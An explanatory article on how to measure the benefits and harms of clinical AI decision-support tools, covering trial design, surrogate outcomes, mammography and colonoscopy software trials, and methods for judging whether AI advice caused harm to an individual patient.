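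Simulations by Agweyu and colleagues suggest that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, put the number at about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Ignoring clustering, a trial of that size with two equal groups could detect a fall from 2% to about 1.8%. These estimates are smaller than the 268,000 patients in the example mainly because they assume different effects or outcomes. The adjusted result in Kenya is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or 0.5 percentage points. If that is the true effect, a trial would need about 11,000 patients per group before allowing for clustering.

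A trial can also be smaller if researchers know which visits the advice is relevant to. In the example, the effect in those visits is 0.5 points. If their baseline risk is also 2%, the trial would need about 11,000 relevant visits per group, out of about 37,000 visits per group in total. Running the software silently for the control group would identify its relevant visits, but this works only if having the AI doesn't change which visits the software flags. It would be risky with AI Consult, because clinicians who used it learned to avoid red alerts, so the flagged visits in the two groups would no longer be alike.

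### The effect among those who followed the advice

The effect as assigned tells a hospital what to expect from installing the software. A clinician may be more interested in what happens when somebody follows the advice. Researchers can estimate this without comparing followers with everyone else:

effect among followers = effect as assigned ÷ difference in the share who followed

In the example, the AI changes 7.5% of decisions, so the effect among followers is 0.15 ÷ 0.075 = 2 points, the figure the example started with. Chen and colleagues used the same method for the Chinese chatbot. Offering it lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. Since 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, using it lowered that share by an estimated 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 points.

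The method assumes that the offer affects patients only if they use the chatbot, that one patient's use doesn't affect another's care, and that the offer doesn't put off anyone who would otherwise have used the chatbot. The contamination test supports the second assumption. The result applies only to the kind of patient who uses a chatbot when offered one. In this trial, these patients were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, and the effect on other patients could be quite different.

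The first assumption is harder to defend when the AI advises clinicians. Wang and Baiocchi call their version full mediation, meaning that the advice can affect the patient only through the clinician's decision. But in the sepsis experiment, some physicians moved partway toward the advice without accepting it. Suppose 0.05 of the 0.15 points in the example came from officers who gave clearer instructions after an alert without changing the treatment. Patients whose treatment changed would then have gained 0.10 ÷ 0.075, or about 1.3 points, but the formula would still give 2.

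The share of clinical officers who followed the recommendation also has to exclude those who would have made the same decision without it. A trial can therefore measure this share only if the software runs in the control group without showing officers its recommendations.

### A trial in which fewer patients died

Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested software that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. The software warned the physician when a patient in the AI group had a high-risk ECG. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the AI group and 4.3% of the control group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

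Almost all of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* puts the difference at 7 lives saved per 100 of these patients. They made up about 10% of the total, so a 7-point reduction among them lowers overall mortality by 0.7 points, the difference between 4.3% and 3.6%. The effect was still detectable after this tenfold dilution because these patients were at such high risk. The figures imply that about 23% of them died without the alert. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 23% to 16% takes only about 500 high-risk patients per group, and the trial had about 800. The software also calculated risk from the ECG itself, which physicians' habits are unlikely to change, so the high-risk patients in the two groups were probably comparable.

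It is less clear how the alert saved lives. High-risk patients in the AI group received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of high-risk patients in the control group. This difference accounts for only about 2 of the 7 percentage points, so most of the apparent benefit involved other causes of death. The confidence interval for the main result also only just excludes no effect, and several authors could profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

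Taj and colleagues classify the trial as randomized by individual patient, so contamination could have biased the estimated benefit in either direction. Physicians who learned from the alerts may have treated control patients better, which would hide some of the benefit. But physicians who came to rely on the alerts may have been reassured when none appeared for control patients whose ECGs were just as worrying, which would exaggerate the benefit.

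A trial of CONCERN, an early warning system that analyzes nurses' records, reduced this risk by randomizing 74 hospital units instead. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions.

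## Outcomes that arrive months or years later

The Taiwanese ECG trial needed only 90 days of follow-up because its high-risk patients were in immediate danger. Software that helps doctors find cancers or precancerous growths may take ten years to save a life, and few of the people screened will benefit.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any polyps, small growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyzes the video and marks possible polyps as the camera moves. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), a BMJ guideline, draws on 44 randomized trials with more than 30,000 participants, but none of the trials measured whether patients later developed cancer.

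Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, used a simulation to estimate that 0.82% of people screened by colonoscopy get bowel cancer within ten years without polyp-detection software and 0.71% with it. By the sample-size formula used for the Kenyan trial, detecting that difference would take about 100,000 people per group, followed for ten years. For the expected difference in deaths, 15 per 10,000 without the software and 13 with it, a trial would need about 560,000 people per group.

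### Joining separate studies

Health technology assessors, who advise health services on which products to use, handle this problem with linked evidence. They combine studies showing that a technology finds more disease with studies showing that doctors treat what they find and that the treatment works. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

cases prevented = extra cases found × share treated × benefit per treated case

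During a colonoscopy, the doctor can usually remove a polyp within minutes of seeing it. Lung nodule software would need much more evidence that detection leads to treatment, since almost a third of the Danish nodule patients had no chest CT scan within a year.

Evidence that removing polyps prevents cancer comes partly from NordICC, a trial that invited people to a single screening colonoscopy. GI & Hepatology News' *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years* reports the main result in its title. Bowel cancer killed 0.41% of people invited and 0.47% of those not invited, a difference that chance could explain.

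Hassan and colleagues simulated groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69, with and without the software. In *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, which sets out a European panel's position, Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues explain that the relation used in the model between adenoma detection and later cancer came from an observational study. They also list the BMJ panel's certainty in each result, on a scale from high to very low.

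| Result | Source | Without the software | With it | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 40 trials | 37 per 100 | 45 per 100 | Low |
| Adenomas missed | 6 trials | 35 per 100 | 16 per 100 | Moderate |
| Bowel cancer within 10 years | Model | 82 per 10,000 | 71 per 10,000 | Very low |
| Bowel cancer deaths within 10 years | Model | 15 per 10,000 | 13 per 10,000 | Low |
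| Patients needing follow-up colonoscopies | Model | 2,645 per 10,000 | 3,280 per 10,000 | Low |

These figures imply that the software prevents one cancer for about every 73 additional patients found to have an adenoma, and sends about 58 more people for follow-up colonoscopies for each cancer prevented. But the 95% confidence interval for cancers runs from 35 fewer to 17 more per 10,000. The panel was more certain about deaths than about cancers, probably because it rated its confidence that the software has little or no effect on deaths, which is easier to support than a specific benefit.

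### When the join fails

Linked evidence works only if the extra cases the software finds resemble those in the treatment studies. If most of them are growths that would never have become dangerous, removing them prevents less cancer than removing the growths doctors already found.

The polyp trials suggest this is a real problem. Doctors found an average of 0.65 adenomas per colonoscopy without the software and 0.87 with it. Advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, rose only from 0.12 to 0.13. So about 18% of the adenomas found without the software were advanced, compared with about 5% of the extra ones found with it. These averages come from different sets of trials, so the comparison is rough. The share of patients with any advanced adenoma or advanced serrated lesion (another precancerous polyp) rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, so the software does find some dangerous growths.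 If the extra adenomas carried half the benefit that the model assumes, the software would prevent five or six cancers per 10,000 people instead of 11. Hassan and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to the assumed effects of screening and of the software.

The link between higher detection rates and fewer cancers also has to hold when software raises the detection rate. Observational studies compare doctors, and a doctor who finds many adenomas unaided may also remove polyps more completely. Software that marks polyps doesn't teach that skill. In GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*, the researcher Nanette van Roermund describes ten-year data linking high-quality colonoscopy to fewer cancers, including more than four years after the procedure. This suggests that some late cancers grow from missed polyps, which supports using the software,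 although this evidence is also about doctors rather than software.

The benefit also depends on the product. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, analyzed eight systems separately in a review for NICE, the body that advises England's health service. In the randomized trials, the increase in the adenoma detection rate ranged from 2% to 36% across systems and was not statistically significant for two of them. A model that uses the average increase would overestimate the benefit of the weakest systems.

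Expert panels have drawn different conclusions from much the same evidence. The BMJ panel made a weak recommendation against routine use because small and uncertain benefits did not seem worth the extra colonoscopies. The European panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favor, reasoning that most patients would accept the burden for a chance of avoiding cancer. Neither panel had studies of what patients think of the software. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* made no recommendation either way. NICE's *New AI tools could help save lives by spotting warning signs* announced that hospitals could use five systems while collecting evidence for four years. According to NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2026), the final guidance recommends six.

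### Early measures that stand in for late ones

A surrogate outcome is an early measure that researchers use in place of a late one, as many do with the adenoma detection rate. A valid surrogate has to respond to the software and predict the late outcome. The software must also have no effect on the late outcome except through the surrogate. In symbols, if S is the surrogate and Y the late outcome:

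P(Y | S, software) = P(Y | S, no software)

If an early result is a valid surrogate for a later outcome, two patients with the same early result should have the same prospects, whether or not their doctors used the software. This condition is the hardest to check, because it requires studies that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The best evidence would be a set of trials in which larger effects on the surrogate went with larger effects on the outcome, but no such set exists for polyp software.

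A surrogate that predicts an outcome can still mislead researchers about what prevents it. Patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to get bowel cancer. But patients with an adenoma remain at higher risk than patients with a clear bowel, which is why doctors bring them back for further colonoscopies. A researcher who relied only on the comparison between patients would wrongly conclude that finding more adenomas causes cancer.

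Researchers can combine several early measures into a surrogate index. They use older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome to estimate the risk of that outcome for each combination. They then apply those risks to the patients in a new trial. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 patients with lung nodules, and the index combines cancer stage and surgery after one year.

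| Situation after one year | Lung cancer deaths within five years among earlier patients | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer found | 2% | 950 | 950 |
| Early cancer, had surgery | 20% | 10 | 20 |
| Early cancer, no surgery | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Late cancer | 80% | 30 | 20 |
| Predicted deaths | | 50 | 44 |

The index predicts six fewer deaths, four years before the actual deaths can be counted. It assumes that treatment has not improved since the earlier patients were ill, and that the AI affected deaths only by changing stage and surgery.

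Overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, makes the index inaccurate. Suppose the AI changes nothing except that doctors find and remove ten harmless early cancers. The true number of deaths is 50 in both groups, but the index predicts 52 in the AI group because it gives the harmless cancers the usual risk. A researcher who looked only at patients with cancer would wrongly conclude that the AI lowered mortality, because adding ten people with harmless cancers would reduce predicted mortality from 62% to 55%.

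### The MASAI mammography trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, shows how much the choice of early measure matters. It randomized 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports early results of 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without it, with a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. The panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But overdiagnosed cancers also tend to be small and localized, so these features don't settle whether the benefit is real.

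The trial's primary outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after the mammogram. Interval cancers are a better surrogate for deaths than detection is, because they rarely include harmless cancers that never cause symptoms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

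| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but they did not show that AI lowers it. Confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 would take roughly 600,000 women per group.

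The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It would still have risen from 74% to 78% if AI had found the same 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women without preventing any interval cancers. More than half of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if every extra cancer had been harmless.

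For every seven extra cancers that screening found, there was about one fewer interval cancer. The other six may be cancers that would have surfaced after more than two years, or overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds could help distinguish these possibilities. If AI only found cancers sooner, and both groups have the same screening afterwards, doctors should find fewer cancers in the AI group in those rounds.

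### Patients who disappear or die of something else

The longer a study lasts, the more patients move away or stop answering calls, and they may differ from those who remain. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, the researchers lose track of 50 in each, and they count 80 deaths with AI and 100 without. If 25 of the missing patients in the AI group have died but only five in the control group, each group has 105 deaths and the benefit disappears. Researchers can report how different the missing patients would have to be to erase the benefit, so that readers can judge whether that is plausible. NordICC avoided the problem because its follow-up over 13 years was complete.

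Patients who join a study late have less time to develop the outcome before the study ends. HMP Global Learning Network reports that in the comparison of colonoscopies before and after AI became common, 0.21% of the earlier patients and 0.11% of the later ones had bowel cancer diagnosed between 6 and 36 months afterwards. The later group included people examined in 2025, who could not have been followed for 36 months by the time the researchers presented their results in May 2026. Unless the researchers allowed for this, shorter follow-up would explain part of the 47% fall.

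Statisticians call death from another cause a competing risk, because a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer develop cancer. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 older patients with lung nodules, 200 die of other causes before cancer could appear, and 80 of the remaining 800 get lung cancer, so 8% of the original group get cancer. An analysis that treats the patients who died as if the study had only lost contact with them would report 10% (80 of 800), as if they could still get cancer.

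The mistake can also hide a benefit. If AI spotted heart disease on the same scans and saved 100 of those 200 patients, 90 people would get lung cancer instead of 80. The AI would appear to cause cancer, although 10% of survivors would get it in both cases. Researchers therefore need to report deaths from other causes alongside the cancers.

### Repeated recommendations

A hospital patient may trigger dozens of alerts, and each can affect the patient's condition before the next. If an early sepsis alert leads to antibiotics, the patient's lactate may be lower six hours later, when the software determines whether to raise another alert. An analyst can't estimate the total effect of both alerts simply by adjusting for the later lactate or by ignoring it. As in trial emulation, adjusting for it would hide some of the first alert's benefit, but ignoring it would treat patients who triggered a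 second alert as comparable to healthier patients who didn't.

Randomizing every alert separately removes the confounding. Researchers testing phone health apps do this in micro-randomized trials, in which the app randomly sends or withholds a prompt, often hundreds of times per person. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defines the effect of one prompt as an "excursion" from the trial's schedule. The original methods covered only outcomes soon after the prompt.

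In *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025), Qian extends the idea to outcomes measured at the end. The distal causal excursion effect compares the final outcome if one particular prompt appears with the final outcome if it doesn't, while every other prompt follows the trial's random schedule:

effect of prompt t = E[Y | prompt t sent, others as scheduled] − E[Y | prompt t not sent, others as scheduled]

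Here the vertical bar means that the researchers set prompt t rather than observed it. Averaging over the other prompts keeps the problem manageable, because 200 yes-or-no prompts have more possible combinations than any trial could have participants. Qian's two estimators also work even if the model of how the outcome depends on patients' characteristics is wrong.

In this invented example, a hospital tests two alerts, showing each to a random half of patients. The table gives deaths per 1,000 patients.

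| | Second alert hidden | Second alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| First alert hidden | 100 | 90 |
| First alert shown | 80 | 78 |

With the second alert shown half the time, average deaths are 95 without the first alert and 79 with it, so the first alert prevents 16. In a hospital that always shows the second alert, the first prevents only 12 (90 minus 78), because the second alert would have prevented some of the same deaths. The estimated effect of one recommendation therefore depends on the schedule for showing the others.

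The method was designed for digital health programs and would be harder to use for hospital alerts. Clinicians may learn from the alerts they see, and one alert among dozens is likely to have a tiny effect on survival, so the trial would need very many patients.

### When the software changes before the results arrive

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial mammography program. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before MASAI's interval cancer results appeared. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018, which radiologists had read without AI.

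The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. Among the 200 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings, the share with the highest score hardly changed (44.5%, compared with 45.0%), although 23 cancers moved up to that score and 24 moved down from it. It is therefore uncertain whether version 2.1 would repeat MASAI's results, and a new trial of every version is impractical.

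Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, propose reusing the old trial. They run the new model on the old trial's patients and calculate the best and worst average outcome it could have produced. The trial must have recorded each patient's true diagnosis, and the method rests on four assumptions:

- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a patient than an incorrect one.
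- People trust a more accurate model more, so its correct predictions help at least as much and its incorrect ones harm at least as much.
- When a model raises no alert, clinicians act as if there were no model. The method works without this assumption, but may give a wider range.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

A hypothetical trial shows how the range arises. One group had an old alert model and the other had none, and a more accurate model now exists. Without any alert model, 89% of patients survive.

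| What the new model does | Share of patients | What the old trial showed | Survival with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises no alert | 60% | 95% survive without an alert | 95% |
| Alerts correctly, as the old model did | 20% | 80% survive with the old model's alert | 80% to 100% |
| Alerts correctly where the old model was silent | 10% | 70% survive without an alert | 70% to 100% |
| Alerts wrongly where the old model was silent | 10% | 98% survive without an alert | 0% to 98% |
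| All patients | 100% | | 80% to 97% |

The range includes 89%, so we can't tell from the old trial whether the new model would save lives. Most of the uncertainty comes from new false alarms, because the method allows for the possibility that every one of them could lead to the patient's death. If doctors were confident that at least 90% of the patients with new false alarms would survive, the lower end of the range would rise from 80% to 89%.

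The researchers tested the method on partly simulated, non-medical data. They took real defendants from an experiment in which American judges saw risk scores before setting bail, then simulated the judges' decisions and whether the defendants came to court. On an outcome scale from 0 to 1, the method gave a range 0.12 wide for a retrained model, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method. For the same model with a much lower alert threshold, the widths were 0.33 and 0.70. The true value was inside the range in all five experiments. But the researchers had programmed the simulated judges to respond more strongly to more precise models, which is close to what the method assumes about trust. The experiments show that the calculation works, but they did not test whether doctors behave this way.

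Researchers can check some of the method's assumptions in a real trial. The first is that a correct prediction never leaves a patient worse off than a wrong one. It is false if patients did better on average under a model that was wrong about them than under one that was right. Even if they didn't, it may still be false, because an average can hide individual patients who were harmed. Cancer screening is a hard case for the method. A correct prediction can harm a woman if it leads to treatment for a cancer that would never have troubled her. The method also requires that predictions not affect the true diagnosis, but a woman may have a recorded cancer only because the software flagged it.

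### Better information or better decisions

A new version of a model may give doctors better information or better advice about how to use the information they have. Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan separate these two effects by comparing four ways of choosing treatment. The survival figures here are invented.

| | Without the AI's result | With the AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' usual decisions | 80% | 82% |
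| The best possible decisions | 83% | 87% |

The total possible gain is 7 percentage points. If doctors first learned to make the best decisions without the AI, they would gain 3 points, and the AI's information would then add 4. If they received the information first, it would add only 2 points, and learning to make the best decisions would then add 5. The value of the information depends on how well doctors use it, so a hospital has to say which comparison it is using.

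The researchers illustrated the distinction with synthetic data resembling a trial of panitumumab, a drug for advanced bowel cancer. A test for mutations in the KRAS gene identifies patients whom the drug is unlikely to help. In the synthetic data, choosing treatment by the test result changed the recommendation for 52% of patients and raised average survival by an estimated 12.6 days (95% confidence interval −8.1 to 33.3). When the treatment rule could already use age, region and general fitness, the test changed 21% of recommendations and the estimated gain fell to 8.2 days (−4.6 to 21.1). The calculation left out patients whose full survival time was unknown. This is acceptable in an illustration, but in a real trial it would tend to remove the longest survivors.

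## Judging whether the AI contributed to harm in a single patient

Hospitals, courts and regulators sometimes have to decide whether an AI recommendation contributed to one patient's death or injury. A trial's average effect can narrow the range of possible answers, as it did for Ann's headache, but it can't give a definite answer for one patient.

### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity is the chance that a patient who came to harm would have avoided it without the exposure. Dawid and colleagues call it the probability of causation, and their reasoning applies equally to harm. Suppose that in a large randomized trial, 3% of patients come to harm when clinicians see an AI's output and 2% when they don't. Of every 1,000 patients, 30 would come to harm with the AI and 20 without it, but the trial can't show how many would come to harm either way. The table gives the two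 extremes for that number.

| Patients per 1,000 | The AI protects nobody | The AI protects as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed with or without the AI | 20 | 0 |
| Harmed only with the AI | 10 | 30 |
| Harmed only without the AI | 0 | 20 |
| Unharmed either way | 970 | 950 |

In the first extreme, the AI caused 10 of the 30 harms, so the probability of necessity is one third. In the second, it caused all 30 and saved 20 other patients, so the probability is 1. The trial's results would be identical. In general, if p₁ is the risk with the AI, p₀ the risk without it and RR the ratio p₁ ÷ p₀:

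max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀) ÷ p₁)

The lower bound is the excess fraction, calculated for harms instead of decisions. The upper bound is 1 unless the two risks add up to more than 100%, so only the lower bound is informative for uncommon harms.

The probability of causation equals its lower bound if the AI never protects anyone who would otherwise have come to harm, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) lists it, along with the absence of confounding, among the assumptions that allow an excess risk to be read as a probability of causation. Monotonicity may be reasonable for a poison, but it is hard to defend for AI advice, which is meant to prevent errors and will probably prevent some while causing others. Dawid and colleagues point out that data can contradict the assumption, by showing a lower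 average risk with the exposure, but can never confirm it.

*Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) shows that monotonicity is not enough to determine the probability of necessity when an outcome has several levels, and adds the condition that the exposure worsens the outcome by at most one level. A late diagnosis could violate that condition by turning a curable cancer into a fatal one.

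The formula also shows that an AI that reduces harm on average may still have caused harm in a particular patient. If the risks were reversed, with 2% of patients harmed with the AI and 3% without it, the AI would prevent a net ten harms per thousand patients. But the bounds would be 0 and 1, so the trial would give no information about whether the AI caused the harm in a particular case.

### Why a doubled risk is read as "more likely than not"

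Civil courts in many countries decide causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning the claim must be more likely true than false. When the risk ratio exceeds 2, the lower bound on the probability of causation exceeds one half, so expert witnesses often treat a doubled risk as proof that the exposure caused the claimant's injury.

A risk ratio above 2 shows that the exposure probably caused the harm only if the risks are unconfounded and the claimant resembles the people in the study. A ratio below 2 doesn't show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. If the risk is 3% with the exposure and 2% without it, the probability of causation is at least one third under the same conditions. A court that rejected the claim because one third is less than one half would be assuming monotonicity (that the exposure never prevents the harm), perhaps without knowing it. Dawid and colleagues sympathize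 with a judge who must rule on the balance of probabilities when the best evidence puts the probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

### Narrowing the range

Knowing more about the patient can raise the lower bound on the probability that a treatment caused the outcome. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, a treatment doubles the recovery rate from 18% to 36%, so it caused at least half of the recoveries among treated patients. But it raises recovery from 12% to 60% in one half of the patients and lowers it from 24% to 12% in the other. For a recovered patient from the first half, the probability that the treatment was the cause is at least 80%. For one from the second half, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If nobody knows which half the patient belongs to, the lower bound is 67%, above the 50% from the overall figures.

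Tian and Pearl's bounds can also combine a trial with routine records. Suppose a trial shows that 20 of every 1,000 patients come to harm without an AI. In routine use at a similar hospital, clinicians open the AI's output for 500 of 1,000 patients. Of those 500, 15 come to harm, as do 14 of the other 500. If nobody had opened the output, about 20 of the 1,000 would have come to harm. Fourteen of those 20 are patients whose clinicians didn't open it, so the other 6 are among the 500 whose clinicians did. At least 9 of the 15 harms, or 60%, would therefore not have happened without the AI. Comparing the two groups directly would give a minimum of only 7%, because clinicians in this example opened the output for patients at lower risk.

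Data on the steps between exposure and outcome can lower the upper bound on the probability of causation. In Ann's case, Dawid and colleagues suppose that aspirin acts entirely through one intermediate event, which happens to 25% of people who take it and 2.5% of those who don't. This narrows the range from 60–100% to 60–76%. For AI advice, the intermediate event is usually the clinician's decision, which a reviewer may be able to observe directly. If the advice could have affected the patient only through one decision, and the clinician made that decision before seeing the advice, the probability that the advice caused the harm is zero, whatever the trials show.

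### Reviewing one case

Reviewers look for that kind of evidence by reconstructing what happened to the patient. Suppose, in a second version of the invented case, the software misses the lung nodule, the radiologist reports a clear scan, and doctors find cancer twenty months later.

| Step | What the reviewers ask | What could end the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the timeline | When did the software run, what did it display, and when did the radiologist open it and sign the report? | The radiologist signed before opening the result |
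| Establish the unaided decision | Would the radiologist have reported the nodule without the software? | The nodule is invisible even to experts who know where to look |
| Follow the later steps | Would the patient have had a second scan, and would treatment have worked? | The cancer had already spread when the software ran |
| List rival causes | What else could explain the late diagnosis? | The cancer grew in a different part of the lung |

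The audit trail provides much of the information needed for the first step. The second step is the hardest, because the radiologist now knows about the cancer and may have legal reasons to blame the software. Instead of relying on that radiologist's account, the hospital can ask other radiologists to read the scan without the software. They should not know the outcome, and the scan should be mixed in with many others, because a radiologist given a single old scan to review will search it for a missed cancer.

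Suppose 7 of 10 such radiologists report the nodule. The reviewers also estimate that a patient with a reported nodule has a 70% chance of getting the follow-up scan, and that a scan at six months would have led to a cure in 60% of cases. The chance that the patient would have been cured without the software is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29%, although each step is more likely than not. The true chance may be lower, because a radiologist who missed the nodule with the software may be less careful than the panel.

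The same harm can have more than one cause, so the probabilities that each factor was a cause can add up to more than 1. Dawid and colleagues describe Ted, who smoked for 20 years beside a busy road and developed lung cancer. Smoking and air pollution could both be causes. A review that attributes 40% of a late diagnosis to the software, 30% to the radiologist and 30% to the booking office divides responsibility, but doesn't show how likely it is that each one was a cause. It is better to ask, for each failure, whether the patient would have escaped harm without it.

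In the original version of the case, removing the software would not have prevented the missed scan, so the software probably didn't contribute to the harm. It would have contributed if the radiologist overlooked this flag because the software had raised too many false ones. Reviewers could find that out only by looking at how the radiologist had handled its other flags.

### Why the drug-reaction scales don't fit advice

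Doctors have long had to judge whether a drug caused one patient's illness, and they use standard scales to make those judgments more consistent. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs its database of suspected drug reactions, use six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, and two for reports with too little information.

A "possible" reaction occurs at a plausible time after the patient took the drug, but disease or another drug could also explain it. A "probable" reaction is unlikely to have another explanation, and the patient's response to stopping the drug is clinically reasonable. A "certain" reaction can't be explained by disease or other drugs, the patient's response to stopping the drug is plausible, and, if a repeat dose is needed as a test, the reaction returns.

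The Naranjo score, which Canadian researchers published in 1981, gives a similar rating by adding points from ten questions. The drug is rated a definite cause of the reaction if the total is 9 or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause at 0 or less. An unknown answer scores 0.

| Naranjo question | Yes | No | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Usable, if anyone has reported the same error by the same version |
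| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Usable, but true of almost every suspected case |
| Did the patient improve when the drug was stopped? | +1 | 0 | Fails, because switching off software doesn't undo a missed diagnosis |
| Did the reaction return when the drug was given again? | +2 | −1 | Fails, because nobody can repeat the decision on the same patient |
| Could other causes alone explain the event? | −1 | +2 | Usable, and the most important question |
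| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Fails; hidden alerts are the nearest equivalent, but they concern other patients |
| Was the drug in the blood at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | Fails; a log of the clinician opening the output shows only exposure |
| Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Fails, because advice has no dose |
| Did the patient react to similar drugs before? | +1 | 0 | Fails, because the reaction is the clinician's |
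| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Usable, but confirms the harm and not its cause |

Only four questions still apply to AI advice, so the highest possible score is 6, or "probable", and only if nothing else could have caused the harm. Most harm from bad advice occurs because an illness goes untreated or receives the wrong treatment, and the illness alone could nearly always explain the harm. When it could, the maximum falls to 3, or "possible". A coincidence would score 2, because the event followed the advice, a test confirmed the event, and another cause could explain it. A strong case and a coincidence would therefore both be rated "possible".

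The WHO categories have the same limit. Read strictly, they put almost every case of harmful advice at "possible", because the two higher categories depend on what happens when the patient stops taking the drug. A reviewer can test some of the same things by running the same version of the software on the same scan to see whether the error repeats, and by asking radiologists to read the scan without the software, which is the nearest thing to withdrawing it.

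### Harmful advice in 1,469 Kenyan records

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) used large-scale case review to assess advice from an earlier version of AI Consult, at the same 16 Penda Health clinics as the later trial. In this version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice, and did so in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. Thirty trained Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations, comparing the clinician's original note, the AI's advice and the final note.

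The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problems were recommending unsuitable drugs and omitting an important possible diagnosis.

| What the clinician did with the harmful advice | Visits |
|---|---|
| Adopted it fully | 25 |
| Adopted it partly | 42 |
| Did not act on it | 48 |

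The final notes included 67 of the harmful recommendations, but the AI's advice also removed some or all of the risk in 118 notes that had contained a safety concern. If both sets of judgments are right, the AI added risk for some patients and removed it for others, which violates monotonicity.

A physician counted a change as caused by the AI only if it matched something specific in the advice and departed from the original note. This rule is sensible, but it can't exclude cases where the clinician was already about to make the same change. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what clinicians were thinking but hadn't yet written down when they pressed the button. The physicians also found 13 visits in which clinicians introduced a new risk unrelated to the advice, so some harmful changes would have happened anyway.

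The reverse problem affects the 67. When the researchers rechecked the major concerns, they found that many were matters of judgment, and that in most the AI had failed to correct something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. That treatment would then appear in the final note, although the AI didn't introduce it. The patient would probably have received the same treatment without the AI, but may have been worse off than with an AI that gave correct advice. One reviewer also raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and only a random 10% of records had a second reviewer.

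Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on helpful advice (22%). This comparison may exaggerate the difference, since clinicians had to change the note to benefit from helpful advice, but some of the harmful advice probably ended up in the final note because they changed nothing.

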